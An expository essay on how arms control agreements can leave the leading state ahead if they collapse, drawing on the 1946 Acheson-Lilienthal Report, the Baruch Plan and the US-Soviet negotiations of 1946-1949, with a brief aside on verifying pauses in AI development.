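# Conditional Advantage-Retention Clauses and the Stability of Arms Control Agreements

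## What it means to keep an advantage if an agreement fails

An arms control agreement between states that do not fully trust one another may collapse, so a state considering joining has to ask where it would stand if that happened. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), written in March 1946 by five consultants to the US State Department, addressed this question in the third of its six criteria for any adequate plan. The plan had to provide security if the parties carried it out, but if it failed, or "the whole international situation" collapsed, it had to leave "any nation such as the United States" still "in a relatively secure position, compared to any other nation".

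A conditional advantage-retention clause, which meets the second half of that criterion, is a term or design feature of an agreement that leaves one party ahead of the others if the agreement fails. The name is a description, not a term of treaty law. The word "clause" is loose, because negotiators can get the same effect through the order of steps or the location of a factory, without writing the advantage into the text. The leader is the party ahead in the technology when the agreement is made, and the follower is the party behind it.

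The 1946 wording is general, but the United States was the only nation that fit the description "such as the United States". The wording could also mean that a nation is relatively secure as long as no other nation is better placed, in which case equal parties would all meet the criterion. The consultants meant more than that, at least for the early years. In their chapter on the transition, in what became known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they promised that in a breakdown the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons", which two rivals cannot both be.

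### The American monopoly and the UN commission

In early 1946 the United States alone had atomic bombs. It also had the plants that made the explosive material and many people who had learned the work by doing it. Britain and Canada shared some of the theory, raw materials and know-how. Hardly anyone in authority expected this lead to last. On 15 November 1945 President Truman read reporters a joint declaration in which he and the British and Canadian prime ministers recognized that no single nation could have a monopoly of the new weapons (Truman Library, 1945). The consultants expected the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years. The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb in August 1949, sooner than the low end of that range.

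The American lead would shrink over time, and international control would make it shrink faster, since knowledge and eventually plants would have to pass to an international agency. The consultants accepted this as an acceleration, "but only acceleration", of something that was going to happen anyway. No clause could have preserved the monopoly permanently, but one could preserve a head start for the United States if the agreement collapsed.

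The November declaration also called for a United Nations commission. In *Disarmament Negotiations*, a chronology that US officials prepared for a later president, the next step falls on 26 December 1945, when the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed in Moscow to sponsor the necessary resolution. The General Assembly adopted it on 24 January 1946. Under the UN General Assembly's *Establishment of a Commission*, every state on the Security Council had a seat on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, and so did Canada when it was not on the Council. The commission was to make proposals on four matters:

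- the exchange of basic scientific information for peaceful ends
- control of atomic energy to ensure that states used it only peacefully
- the elimination of atomic weapons, and other weapons of mass destruction, from national armaments
- safeguards, "by way of inspection and other means", to protect states that complied against those that did not

The UN Atomic Energy Commission's work was to proceed in separate stages, each of which had to build confidence before the next began. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a Congressional Research Service study of the negotiations, reports that the Americans pressed for this wording in Moscow. The Soviets agreed mainly because the West accepted a close tie between the commission and the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Before the commission first met, the United States, which was ahead, therefore had a principle it could use to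 hold things back, while the Soviet Union could block action in the Security Council.

The United States still needed a plan to present. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, chaired a committee to find one, and the committee appointed the five consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. Their report is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report after the two men.

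### The forms a clause can take

In the simplest form, the leader promises to give up its weapons and plants but does so near the end of the schedule, when the other parties have already accepted controls. In the letter that opens the report by Barnard and colleagues, Acheson's committee pointed out that the 1946 plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when it proposed the plan or when the international agency started work. Production had to stop at some stage, but the committee left the date to the US government. If the agreement had collapsed before that date, the United States would still have had bombs in store and a running production line.

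The location of a plant can also preserve the leader's advantage. An agreement may transfer legal ownership of a plant to an international body while the plant stays where it is, among the leader's workers and within reach of its army. If the agreement fails, legal ownership matters little. The consultants relied on this when they noted that the existing atomic plants would remain on American soil throughout the changeover.

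A lead in knowledge is harder to keep than a lead in facilities, because a state cannot take back a design it has disclosed the way it can reoccupy a factory. A state that wants to keep such a lead therefore has to delay disclosure. In November 1945, the United States, Britain and Canada offered to share basic science at once with any nation that would reciprocate, but withheld the details of industrial application until there were enforceable safeguards. Guidance for American military representatives at the United Nations, since published by the State Department, similarly required a satisfactory solution on controls before the United States agreed to disclose any specialized technology.

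Acheson's committee estimated that disclosing the facts needed just to discuss the plan might save as much as a year for a nation that had the industry, scientists and ore to build atomic weapons in five years. It doubted that any country apart from Britain and Canada could build them that quickly, and it thought the disclosure would make no appreciable difference to a longer program.

A reserve is capability that a party keeps in storage or readiness so that it can resume an activity the agreement limits. For example, after the 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, the United States stayed ready to resume them. A reserve insures a party against the agreement failing, but it is an advantage only if it is larger than the other parties' reserves or can be used faster.

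A side that lifts sanctions in return for limits on a technology can keep the right to restore them. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, the other participants could restore UN sanctions through a procedure that no veto could block. Such a right gives its holder an advantage in economic pressure, but not necessarily in weapons.

Another difference, which matters a good deal to a follower, is the role of fault. A party normally invokes a right to restore penalties by alleging that somebody broke the terms, but a plant on the leader's territory gives the leader the same advantage even if the leader caused the collapse. The third criterion of 1946 was conditional on failure and did not mention fault. Acheson had reasons for wanting it that way. According to Wu, he told the consultants that a crisis with the Soviet Union over something unrelated to atomic energy could sabotage the whole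 effort.

### Unequal limits and withdrawal clauses

These devices differ from an unequal limit, which gives one party more than another while the treaty is in force. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan could keep roughly three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. That advantage did not depend on the treaty failing. The distinction is a little blurred, since the smaller navy also starts from behind when the treaty ends. But a conditional clause can operate even when an agreement's limits are equal. For example, two states may both have zero bombs while one is a month from its first and the other is four years away.

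An ordinary withdrawal clause, by contrast, lets a party leave lawfully, usually after a notice period. A member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. Every member has the same right, so the right by itself gives no member an advantage. The three months are more useful to a state with an idle plant than to a state without one, but that advantage comes from the plant rather than the clause.

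### Fallback position, breakout time and detection time

A party's fallback position is what it would have, relative to the other parties, on the day the agreement ended. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project and sat on Acheson's committee, wanted the stages of the plan to be explicit enough to show "where the American people would come out" if someone double-crossed them.

The consultants saw that whether a country keeps its advantage depends on whom it is compared with and at what point. They wanted to compare the American position of 1946 with the position while nations were adopting the plan and putting it into effect, and with the position once it was fully running. They also wanted to know where the country would be some years later if it had to give up on international control and look after itself. This last comparison is the easiest to forget. A leader might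 come out of a failed agreement ahead of its rival but worse off than if it had never signed, because it had taught the rival something in the meantime. A conditional advantage-retention clause secures the lead over the rival but does not guarantee that joining was worth it.

Breakout time is how long a party needs to gain the forbidden capability after deciding to break the agreement. According to Wu, the consultants estimated that a nation that seized the international agency's plants on its territory would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a significant threat. Detection time runs from the start of a violation until the other parties are confident of it. Confidence requires more than suspicion, so the second criterion of 1946 called for danger signals that were "unambiguous and reliable" and early enough for other nations to act on.

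What the others have left is the difference:

time to respond = breakout time − detection time

If breakout takes twelve months and detection takes three, the other states have nine months to protest, impose sanctions, arm themselves or go to war, but they have none if detection also takes twelve. They would see the open seizure of a plant almost at once, so the consultants' one-year estimate gives them nearly a year of warning. A secret plant might give them no warning, however long it took to build.

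The same subtraction appears in current work on artificial intelligence. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers checking compliance in near real time, which would require a cheating state to complete any decisive move extremely fast, perhaps within hours. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI development during which growing computing power reduces the time needed for a secret advance, so the time to respond shrinks for as long as the pause lasts.

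Breakout times also give a rough measure of a fallback position. A state that is a month from a bomb has a lead of almost four years over one that is four years away. The leader can protect that lead by keeping plants and trained people ready, so that its own breakout time stays short, or by keeping its knowledge secret, so that the follower's stays long. Either course weakens the agreement. For example, a leader that could rearm within a month could also cheat within a month.

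Verification means checking whether parties are keeping the terms. It includes inspecting declared sites and looking for hidden ones, and the hidden sites caused more trouble in the 1946 negotiations. Inspection can be laborious, and Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant for enriching uranium would need 300 inspectors if a national government operated it. Good verification shortens detection time, but to lengthen breakout time the parties have to restrict what each of them may own or operate.

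Sequencing is the order in which parties disclose information, admit inspectors, and give up or transfer capabilities. It matters most between an agreement's adoption and its full operation, when some parties have made their sacrifices and others have not. In 1946, the United States wanted working controls before it disposed of its bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs prohibited and destroyed before international control began. Either order, if completed, would lead to international control and the elimination of the bombs, but they differ in who would be exposed if the process stopped halfway.

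### Why the two sides may never agree

A clause is prudent for the leading state, which is being asked to give up something real in return for promises, some of them from a rival. It does not want to have disarmed if those promises turn out to be worthless. In July 1946 Truman wrote to Bernard Baruch, his delegate to the UN commission, that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure the rest of the world could not arm against it.

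To the follower, the same term means opening its territory to inspectors and giving up its own program, yet still being the weaker party if the agreement ends. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, denounced Baruch's plan that October as a device for maintaining the American monopoly. It is unclear how far the term itself caused the Soviet refusal. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, before the plan existed, and he may not have been willing to stop it on any terms.

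Even so, the difficulty does not depend on Stalin. The side that is ahead may insist on such a term, and the side that is behind may refuse to accept it. Whether both would sign and keep to any version depends on how large the retained advantage is, how long it lasts, and what each side could do to the other in the meantime.

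## How the Acheson-Lilienthal plan kept the United States ahead during the transition

The five consultants who wrote the 1946 plan were mostly managers and engineers. They included Lilienthal; Chester Barnard, president of New Jersey Bell Telephone; Charles Thomas, a vice president of the chemical company Monsanto; and Harry Winne, who was in charge of engineering policy at General Electric. The only physicist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory that built the first bombs. Barnard and colleagues recalled that they had started far apart on 23 January, expecting only to set out several alternatives and their weaknesses. Within about a month they had agreed on the essentials of one plan. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, published it as a basis for discussion, not as government policy.

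In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* they required that any adequate plan

1. reduce the enforcement of a policy against atomic warfare to manageable proportions
2. give reliable danger signals early enough for other nations to act
3. provide security if the parties carried it out, and leave a nation such as the United States relatively secure if it failed
4. develop the beneficial uses of atomic energy instead of only policing and suppressing
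5. cope with new dangers as the field developed
6. minimize rivalry between nations in the dangerous activities

The consultants did not rank these criteria, and the third and sixth conflict. A plan that meets the third by keeping one nation ahead gives that nation's rivals a reason to keep competing, which the sixth was meant to prevent.

### Why inspection was not enough

Like most people in 1946, the consultants began with the idea of inspection. Each nation would run its own atomic industry and promise not to make bombs, and international inspectors would check that it kept the promise.

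They gave this up because much of the work is the same for peaceful and military purposes. A reactor that supplies heat also makes plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. Such a reactor is legal, so an inspector who finds one has to work out what its owner intends to do with the plutonium. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concluded that every stage from ore to weapon would need some kind of control, because control at any single stage would be too unreliable.

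Inspection would also have been hard to staff. Inspectors would have had to know as much as the people they inspected, since they could not look for a device if they did not know its working principle. But able scientists would not have wanted to spend their careers auditing others and looking for bad faith. The 300 inspectors estimated for one diffusion plant would have had to check people of every rank as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists (and probably students) were working. The consultants expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would.

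The Acheson-Lilienthal report gave the most weight to rivalry between nations. If nations owned the dangerous plants, each would suspect the others of cheating, and that suspicion would itself be a strong reason to start a secret program. In the report's view, no amount of technical skill could make inspection work under that pressure. The report still called inspection a vital part of any system, but it aimed to reduce inspection to a job that inspectors could do.

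### What the Authority would own

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an international agency under the United Nations, the Atomic Development Authority, which would do the dangerous work itself. The Authority would have exclusive jurisdiction over raw materials, production plants and research on atomic explosives.

The Authority would begin by owning or leasing every useful deposit of uranium and thorium in the world, operating the mines and refineries, and keeping the stockpiles. Control of uranium was essential because, as Barnard and colleagues explained, it was the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction. Thorium could also yield explosive material, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start the process. The Authority would also build and run the reactors that made plutonium and the plants that separated uranium-235, the other bomb material.

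The consultants called an activity dangerous if it helped a nation obtain the raw materials, produce plutonium or uranium-235 of sufficient quality and quantity, or make weapons from them. Nations could keep everything else, under license where necessary. That included radioactive tracers for medicine, small research reactors, and power reactors that burned denatured fuel, meaning plutonium or uranium-235 containing an additive that had to be removed before the material could be used in a bomb. The consultants thought a nation that diverted the fuel from one such power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons. They admitted that better techniques might someday make denatured material usable in weapons, so the Authority would have to keep re-examining the line between safe and dangerous work.

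### Seizure as a danger signal

International ownership makes a violation easier to recognize. If only the Authority may mine uranium, a mine opened by anyone else is what *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* calls a "red light", and nobody has to prove what the ore is for. The same is true of reactors, since finding an unlawful plant is much easier than showing that a lawful one is being misused.

Hidden plants were still a problem, though the consultants doubted that a nation could conceal a whole program from mine to bomb. They tentatively suggested that if the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it should present its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could then ask the nation concerned to grant access.

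A nation might also seize the Authority's plants on its own territory. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* acknowledged that the Authority could not stop this, since any United Nations guard would be little more than a token. The charter would instead distribute plants and stockpiles geographically to keep a "strategic balance" among nations, so that if one nation seized its plants, the others would have similar ones at home. The consultants expected an open seizure to give the other nations about a year of warning. To keep that period long, the Authority would hold small stocks, denature them where it could, and choose plant designs that were hard to convert.

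Wu quotes a scenario that a member of the group sketched during the drafting. The ruler of an imaginary country, Ruritania, sends soldiers to expel the Authority's staff from a plant. He has the scientists he needs, but building a bomb will take him about a year. In the meantime, the other members go to war against him with conventional weapons, first attacking the plant from the air. This warning is useful only because the other members have the forces to act on it. Baruch later thought the warning might be as short as three months.

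In 1946, all the plants were in the United States. The consultants conceded that other nations then had no security against atomic attack beyond American good intentions, or whatever they might gain from secret programs of their own. Balance would come only after the Authority had built plants in other countries and was operating them.

### How the transition came into the report

In their first draft, the consultants wrote almost nothing about how to get from the American monopoly to the finished system. According to Wu, they asserted only that a survey of raw materials had to come first. Acheson's committee received that draft about ten days before it forwarded the final report, and three of its members wanted more: Groves; Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research; and James Conant, the president of Harvard.

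Bush argued that introducing international control in a single step would leave the Soviet Union militarily superior, because the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now depended on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large forces. Acheson saw the first phase as a test of other nations' intentions. If they cooperated, the next phase could begin, and if they showed bad faith, the process would stop.

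The consultants were unhappy about adding a section on stages. They expected the transition to come in orderly steps, but they thought writing the steps down would imply distrust of other nations and mark the plan as American. They also expected that someone else would write the section if they refused. In the end they agreed to treat the subject in a "speculative way", and in the added section they promised the United States a favorable position if the plan broke down.

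### The order of the steps

The section divides the transition into a period of negotiation, before the Authority exists, and a period of building up, after nations have ratified its charter. Acheson (1946), in *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the committee's covering letter, described at least four points at which the United States would have to disclose information, and a parallel progression for physical control. Put side by side, they look like this:

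| Point in the transition | What the United States discloses | What the Authority controls |
|---|---|---|
| The United Nations and national legislatures debate the plan | Facts needed to judge whether the plan can work | Nothing, since it does not exist yet |
| Governments establish the Authority | Most of the remaining scientific knowledge, but no know-how | Raw materials, as its first major task |
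| The Authority is ready for industrial production | Technology and know-how for the plants | Production plants |
| The Authority is ready for research on explosives | How to construct a bomb | Explosives |

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* put raw materials first, calling control of uranium and thorium an essential prerequisite for all further progress. That control required a geological survey, so nations would have to admit the Authority's experts to their territory near the beginning. In the early years, the charter might still limit the Authority's freedom to change how raw materials were distributed among nations. Meanwhile, the Authority could set up laboratories, allow the use of tracers and small reactors, and plan future plants. It might also begin keeping accounts of what the American production plants were doing, so the United States would have come under some outside scrutiny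 at this stage while still running the plants.

The first disclosures were modest. Delegates needed enough theory to understand the proposals and to be sure that nobody was withholding anything important, and the consultants thought that this involved almost no know-how. They checked this against a December 1945 list in which seven scientists, assuming no international control, had sorted the wartime project's secrets into those they recommended releasing at once, releasing eventually, and withholding. Everything the delegates needed was already public, in the first class, or among about a third of the items in the second. The United States would therefore have been disclosing things that its own experts wanted to publish anyway, though some of them sooner.

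Getting information sooner could still help a rival, though the consultants were less willing than Acheson's committee to estimate how much time it would save. The saving might be insignificant or as much as a year or so, and they could not tell which without knowing how far the rival program had progressed.

The later disclosures depended on what the Authority needed for its work. Once nations had agreed on the stages, the United States would have to give the Authority all the practical and theoretical information that each stage required. Secrecy could therefore preserve an American advantage only until the stage that required disclosure. The consultants warned against withholding information even that long if it could be avoided, because an Authority that received too little might never begin to function.

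The consultants listed what the United States would eventually have to close down or transfer: its raw materials, the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, its bombs, its stocks of material that had not been denatured, and the bomb plant and laboratory at Los Alamos. They set no dates for these steps and left the timing to negotiation. The charter might require a certain number of years to pass before a given step, or require the Authority to certify first that it had satisfactory control of raw materials.

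### Where the advantage lies

The consultants based the American fallback position on what they called "material things", and "less and less" on keeping other nations ignorant. The American uranium, bombs and plants would stay where they were during the negotiations and the Authority's early planning, and the plants could keep operating as before. If the plan broke down, the United States could take over the plants, which would still be on its soil.

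The American bomb stockpile added to this advantage, since Acheson's letter left open when the United States would stop making bombs. Wu quotes a historian who inferred that production would continue because the report gave no date for stopping it. If it had continued, the American advantage could have grown during the early transition. For example, if other nations had handed their uranium mines to the Authority in the second year and American production had continued until the sixth, the American stockpile would have grown for another four years, while no other nation could lawfully have started its own.

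Relying on the plants is awkward because, once the Authority owned them, the United States would have to seize them to use its advantage, and the plan treats interference with an international plant as the clearest possible sign of danger. The consultants wrote openly that the warning would give the United States time to prepare for atomic warfare "if we take over the available facilities". They meant a takeover in response to someone else's violation, but a foreign government watching American troops enter Oak Ridge might not be able to tell whether the United States was responding to the plan's collapse or causing it.

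### Can the schedule be left to diplomats?

The consultants left the dates open partly because they thought a wide range of schedules would work equally well once the plan's practical requirements were met. Control of raw materials had to come first, and the Authority needed time for research before it could build reactors. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* said that the timing of the American sacrifices might be decisive for the plan's acceptability but would not affect its "operability". That timing depended on the motives of governments and on the political background, which the five consultants could not settle in advance.

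This is true of the finished system. Suppose the United States stops making bombs in the first year and transfers its plants in the third under one schedule, but does so in the eighth and tenth years under another. If both schedules are completed, the Authority ends up owning the same things and can do the same work.

The two schedules differ if the agreement collapses in the fifth year. Under the slower one, the United States still has its own plants and has kept adding to its stockpile. Under the faster one, it stopped production four years earlier and has handed over the plants, though they are still within its reach. The consultants' third criterion is what happens when the plan fails, and that depends largely on the schedule. By their own standard, then, the schedule affects whether the plan is adequate as well as whether governments will like it.

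The schedule also affects whether the plan can operate. The consultants argued against inspection on the grounds that national ownership of dangerous plants creates fear, and that fear drives nations into secret programs which no inspectorate can contain. For most of the transition, the United States would still own dangerous plants and hold bombs. The longer this lasted, the more reason other nations would have to hide ore from the Authority's geologists or keep a laboratory going, yet every other step depends on control of ore. Barnard and colleagues noted that events during the transition would influence how much inspection the finished system needed, and that faster control of raw materials would make the most burdensome kinds of inspection easier to avoid.

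The consultants had reason not to set the dates themselves, since only governments could agree to them and a timetable written in Washington would have had the American stamp that the consultants wanted to avoid. But they could have given the negotiators more to work with, such as estimates of how quickly the United States could restart a closed plant, or how many plants the Authority would need abroad before the United States could safely dispose of its bombs. Without such estimates, another government could not work out how exposed it would be, or for how long. According to Wu, Bush wanted the stages to be clear enough to make the plan acceptable, perhaps because clear stages would give other nations more confidence that the United States meant to give up its monopoly. She also found that the American planners said very little about what it would take to get Soviet acceptance. They postponed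 the schedule, where that question was hardest to avoid.

### A promise that only one nation can have

The plan meets the third criterion differently during and after the transition. During the transition, the United States is ahead, so its rivals cannot be. Afterwards, the major powers have similar plants on their territory, and none gains an immediate advantage by seizing them.

The transition does not meet the criterion even if the criterion is read as a minimum rather than a ranking. Suppose every nation would be secure enough if it always had a year's warning before anyone else could attack it with atomic weapons. All nations could have that at once, and the finished plan comes close to providing it. But as long as the United States has bombs in store, its breakout time is zero and other nations have no time to respond. The Soviet Union would get its year of warning only after the United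 States had disposed of its bombs, and the plan gives no date for that.

Even the final balance would leave out any nation with no plant on its soil, since *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* says only that none of the "major powers" would need to feel insecure. The report does not settle how many plants there would be or where they would go. Counting by nation could also mislead. If the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had one plant each, they would be equal on paper, but the Soviet government would probably have counted the American and British plants together against its own.

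### Why the advantage shrinks toward the end

The consultants expected nearly everything special about the American position to disappear by the time the plan was in reasonably full operation. The time estimates from 1946 roughly illustrate how this would happen. In this illustration, a rival could build atomic weapons in five years on its own, or in four with the help of the first disclosures, and any nation that seized a finished plant would need one year to build them.

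| State of affairs at the collapse | United States needs | Rival needs | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| American bombs in store, no plants abroad | No time | 4 to 5 years | 4 to 5 years |
| American bombs gone, no plants abroad | 1 year | 4 to 5 years | 3 to 4 years |
| American bombs in store, a plant in the rival's territory | No time | 1 year | 1 year |
| American bombs gone, a plant in the rival's territory | 1 year | 1 year | None |

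These crude figures leave out the later disclosures, which would help the rival, and American experience in making bombs, which would help the United States. Still, they suggest that building a plant in the rival's territory reduces the American lead more than giving up the bombs does. Giving up the bombs shortens the lead by about a year in this comparison, since the United States could replace them from its own plants, while a plant abroad saves the rival three or four years. A leading country that focused on keeping its weapons until last could therefore lose most of its lead before giving up any bombs.

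The consultants' assurance that the United States would be in a favorable position "at all times" during the transition therefore becomes weaker as the transition goes on. It may remain true until the last day, but by then the advantage might be only a lead of a few months and some experienced engineers. If the plan collapsed at that point, the United States would have much less of an advantage than it had in 1946, and its rival would have a plant that the Authority had built.

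The plan's share of this loss depends on how long the monopoly would have lasted without it, and American officials disagreed widely about that. According to Wu, Bush and Conant estimated in 1945 that the Soviet Union would need three or four years to build a bomb, whereas Groves thought twenty much more likely, which Conant called "highly unsafe". If Groves was right, an eight-year transition would have ended the monopoly more than a decade early. It would have made very little difference if Bush and Conant were right, because the monopoly would have ended by the middle of the transition anyway. In that case the transition would not have been very cautious either, since a rival that kept a secret program going could have had a bomb before the United States gave up its plants. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, much closer to Bush and Conant's estimate than to Groves's.

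By the end of the transition, the United States would have relied on the same protections as every other nation: the Authority's control of uranium, the warning that a seizure would give, and the plants on its own soil. Bush's point about armies matters most here, because balancing atomic plants would not have balanced military power. In the Ruritanian scenario, the other nations use their year of warning to fight a conventional war. If the Soviet Union had seized the plants on its soil, the others would have had to fight the large army it had kept after 1945.

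## Why the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree, 1946-1949

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch to present an American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, had assured the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in writing that there would be no treaty and no disclosures without safeguards. According to Wu, he resented the publication of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report because it could make him a "messenger boy", and he insisted on a say in the plan's contents. He presented the plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed taking the main steps in the opposite order.

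### What Baruch added

Baruch kept the proposal for an international authority in charge of dangerous atomic work, but he added punishment for violations. Lilienthal conceded that the March plan was only a warning device, and he and Acheson argued that absolute security was unattainable. Baruch thought a few months' warning would be of little use unless nations had already agreed to act on it. His delegation listed the offenses that would call for action: possessing or using a bomb, possessing or separating the material for one, seizing the authority's property, interfering with its work, and running a dangerous project without a license. The Security Council would decide the penalty, which could be war, and no permanent member could veto it.

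This reversed the American position of the year before. In the UN Charter negotiations, the United States had strongly supported the veto because the administration would not let the Council order American forces into action without American consent. Acheson's committee and the consultants unanimously opposed Baruch's penalties as unworkable, but Truman approved them.

Baruch also made the conditions for disposing of American bombs harder to meet by adding penalties. In March, Acheson's committee had left the date of disposal open, and Baruch did not set one either. He promised that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once a system of control was working effectively and penalties were in place.

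The commission's majority later recommended that the commission itself decide when each stage was complete, and therefore whether the condition had been met. Ten of its twelve members voted for the American approach, so the Soviet Union would have depended on countries friendly to the United States to decide when the Americans had to disarm.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the episode for lessons about governing later technologies, describes the early stages of Baruch's plan as a "hidden U.S. veto". Baruch, like the consultants, wanted a survey of raw materials first. The Soviet Union would therefore have revealed where its uranium was before the United States gave up anything comparable, and the United States could have stopped there if it disliked what the survey found.

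Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, made the same objection to Truman in July 1946. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. In his view, the United States was asking for this information before it would decide whether to continue negotiating, while it held bombs, working bomb plants, long-range bombers and bases around the world. Truman asked Wallace to leave the cabinet later that year, after Wallace criticized American policy in public.

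### Gromyko's order, and where a collapse would have left each side

Gromyko wanted governments to begin with a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons. They would destroy existing bombs within three months, a deadline that affected only the United States. Each government would pass its own laws to punish violators, and the veto would still apply. Two committees would then work on the exchange of scientific information and on ways to make sure the parties kept the ban.

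The historian Joseph Nogee, whom Wu quotes, thought the Soviet proposal was "no plan at all" because Gromyko said so little about what control would consist of. The Soviet delegates recognized that a ban might not lead to a second agreement on control. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians doubt the Soviet Union expected the United States to accept the proposal.

The table below shows how the two orders differ if each stops halfway. Baruch's stops after the authority has taken control of raw materials, and Gromyko's after the United States has destroyed its bombs.

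| | Halfway through Baruch's order | Halfway through Gromyko's order |
|---|---|---|
| Still to come | Disposal of American bombs | Any system of control |
| The United States holds | Bombs, plants, trained staff, and a survey of Soviet ore | Plants, trained staff, and probably the material from its old bombs |
| The Soviet Union holds | A large army and some newly disclosed science | A large army and any bomb program it has kept going unseen |

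Under Gromyko's order of steps, the United States would have given up less than the word "destruction" suggests. Workers can take a bomb apart quickly, but the uranium or plutonium inside it takes years to produce. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed an amendment requiring the destruction of all finished and unfinished weapons. It agreed that the nuclear material should be kept, but the amendment did not provide for its control. The American delegate replied that the material was the real danger. He was right, but keeping the material would also have allowed the United States to rebuild its bombs well before a country starting from ore could build its first. The United States would have had no way to know, however, whether the Soviet Union had started building one, so there would have been no limit on the detection time for a Soviet violation.

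Under Baruch's sequence, the Soviet Union would have given up the chance to catch up, and a survey would also have shown American planners where Soviet uranium came from. Zaidi and Dafoe note that in the late 1940s those planners had so little intelligence that they had great difficulty choosing targets for an air attack. If the agreement had collapsed after the survey, the United States would have had the bombs and better information for choosing targets.

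### The negotiations at the United Nations

In July 1946, Gromyko said that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". That month the United States tested atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll. The tests are unlikely to have strengthened its claim that it was ready to give up such weapons.

With the political talks stuck, the delegates asked a scientific committee whether effective control was possible. On 2 October the committee reported that it had found nothing in the available facts to suggest that it was impossible. The Soviet member called the conclusions hypothetical because they rested on limited information, mostly from the United States. The committee had deliberately left politics out, so its answer did not bring the two sides any closer on whether control or disarmament should come first. In a speech that month, Baruch asked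 why America alone should "be asked to make sacrifices" by disarming before the control system existed.

The Soviet Union vetoed the Baruch Plan a year and a half after December 1946, the date that accounts often give. In the December vote, ten members voted in favor, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council and treat the abstentions as an effective veto. Wu, who worked from the UN documents, places it in the Atomic Energy Commission. Wu is right, because twelve members took part and the Security Council had only eleven in 1946. The commission had twelve because Canada also sat on it. The abstentions did not block anything, and the commission sent its report to the Council on 31 December.

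| Date | Body | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 1946 | Commission, on its first report | 10 in favor; the Soviet Union and Poland abstained |
| March 1947 | Security Council | Returned the matter to the commission for further work |
| September 1947 | Commission, on its second report | 10 in favor; the Soviet Union opposed, Poland abstained |
| Summer 1948 | Security Council, on approving all the commission's reports | Soviet veto |
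| November 1948 | General Assembly, on the majority plan | 40 in favor, 6 opposed, 4 abstained; not binding |

Baruch and his staff resigned after the December vote, but the American position changed little. During 1947, the Soviet Union offered 12 amendments to the first report. One would have let the control body decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Bernhard Bechhoefer, a State Department official who worked on early arms control negotiations and later wrote their history, thought the Americans should have asked which cases the Soviets had in mind. Asking might have turned a quarrel about the veto into a more manageable one about the inspectors' powers. Wu blames Baruch for missing the chance, but Baruch had already left, so the fault lay at least partly with those who took over his policy.

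The Soviet Union also made a concession on inspection by agreeing to periodic visits to declared facilities, but it opposed stationing inspectors permanently in any country. The majority complained that this virtually ignored hidden plants, and an American assessment described the proposed inspection as mostly bookkeeping and reports. The majority's proposals were much more intrusive. The commission's second report contained 21 proposals on the rights and limits of inspectors, six of them about hidden activities, including rules on when an inspector would need a warrant. In April 1948 the commission rejected the Soviet proposals, saying they ignored existing technical knowledge.

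That autumn, at the General Assembly in Paris, the Soviet Union gave up its demand that the ban come first. It proposed that governments sign one convention banning atomic weapons and another establishing control, and bring both into force at the same time. This dealt with the American complaint that a ban might never lead to a control treaty. But the United States would still have disarmed before the controls worked, because bombs take only months to dismantle, while surveying the world's uranium and building an inspectorate might take years. The controls would also probably have been the periodic visits that the majority had already rejected. The Assembly endorsed the majority plan instead.

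The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Truman announced the test on 23 September, which Wu gives as the date of the explosion. In November the General Assembly suspended the negotiations.

### Would giving up the advantage have been enough?

Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had more than enough causes. If those causes were independent, removing any one of them, including the advantage that the United States meant to retain, would have made no difference. But Zaidi and Dafoe describe the causes as interrelated, so removing one might have changed the outcome by affecting the others.

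The answer also depends on how much of its advantage the United States would have given up. A modest concession would have been to stop making bombs and put the existing ones under international guard on the day the treaty took effect. A larger one would have been to accept Gromyko's three-month deadline. Neither would have made the two countries equal, because the United States would have kept its plants and trained staff.

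There is good evidence that the retained monopoly mattered to the Soviet government, or at least to its public case. In its first detailed attack on Baruch's plan, the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* concentrated on the stages and asked why the United States should go on making bombs through most of them. The Soviet delegation kept to its own order of steps for more than two years. Wu sees this as part of a lasting dislike among Soviet leaders of bargaining from an inferior military position. One explanation for the late start of the strategic arms talks with the United States is that Soviet leaders were waiting for parity.

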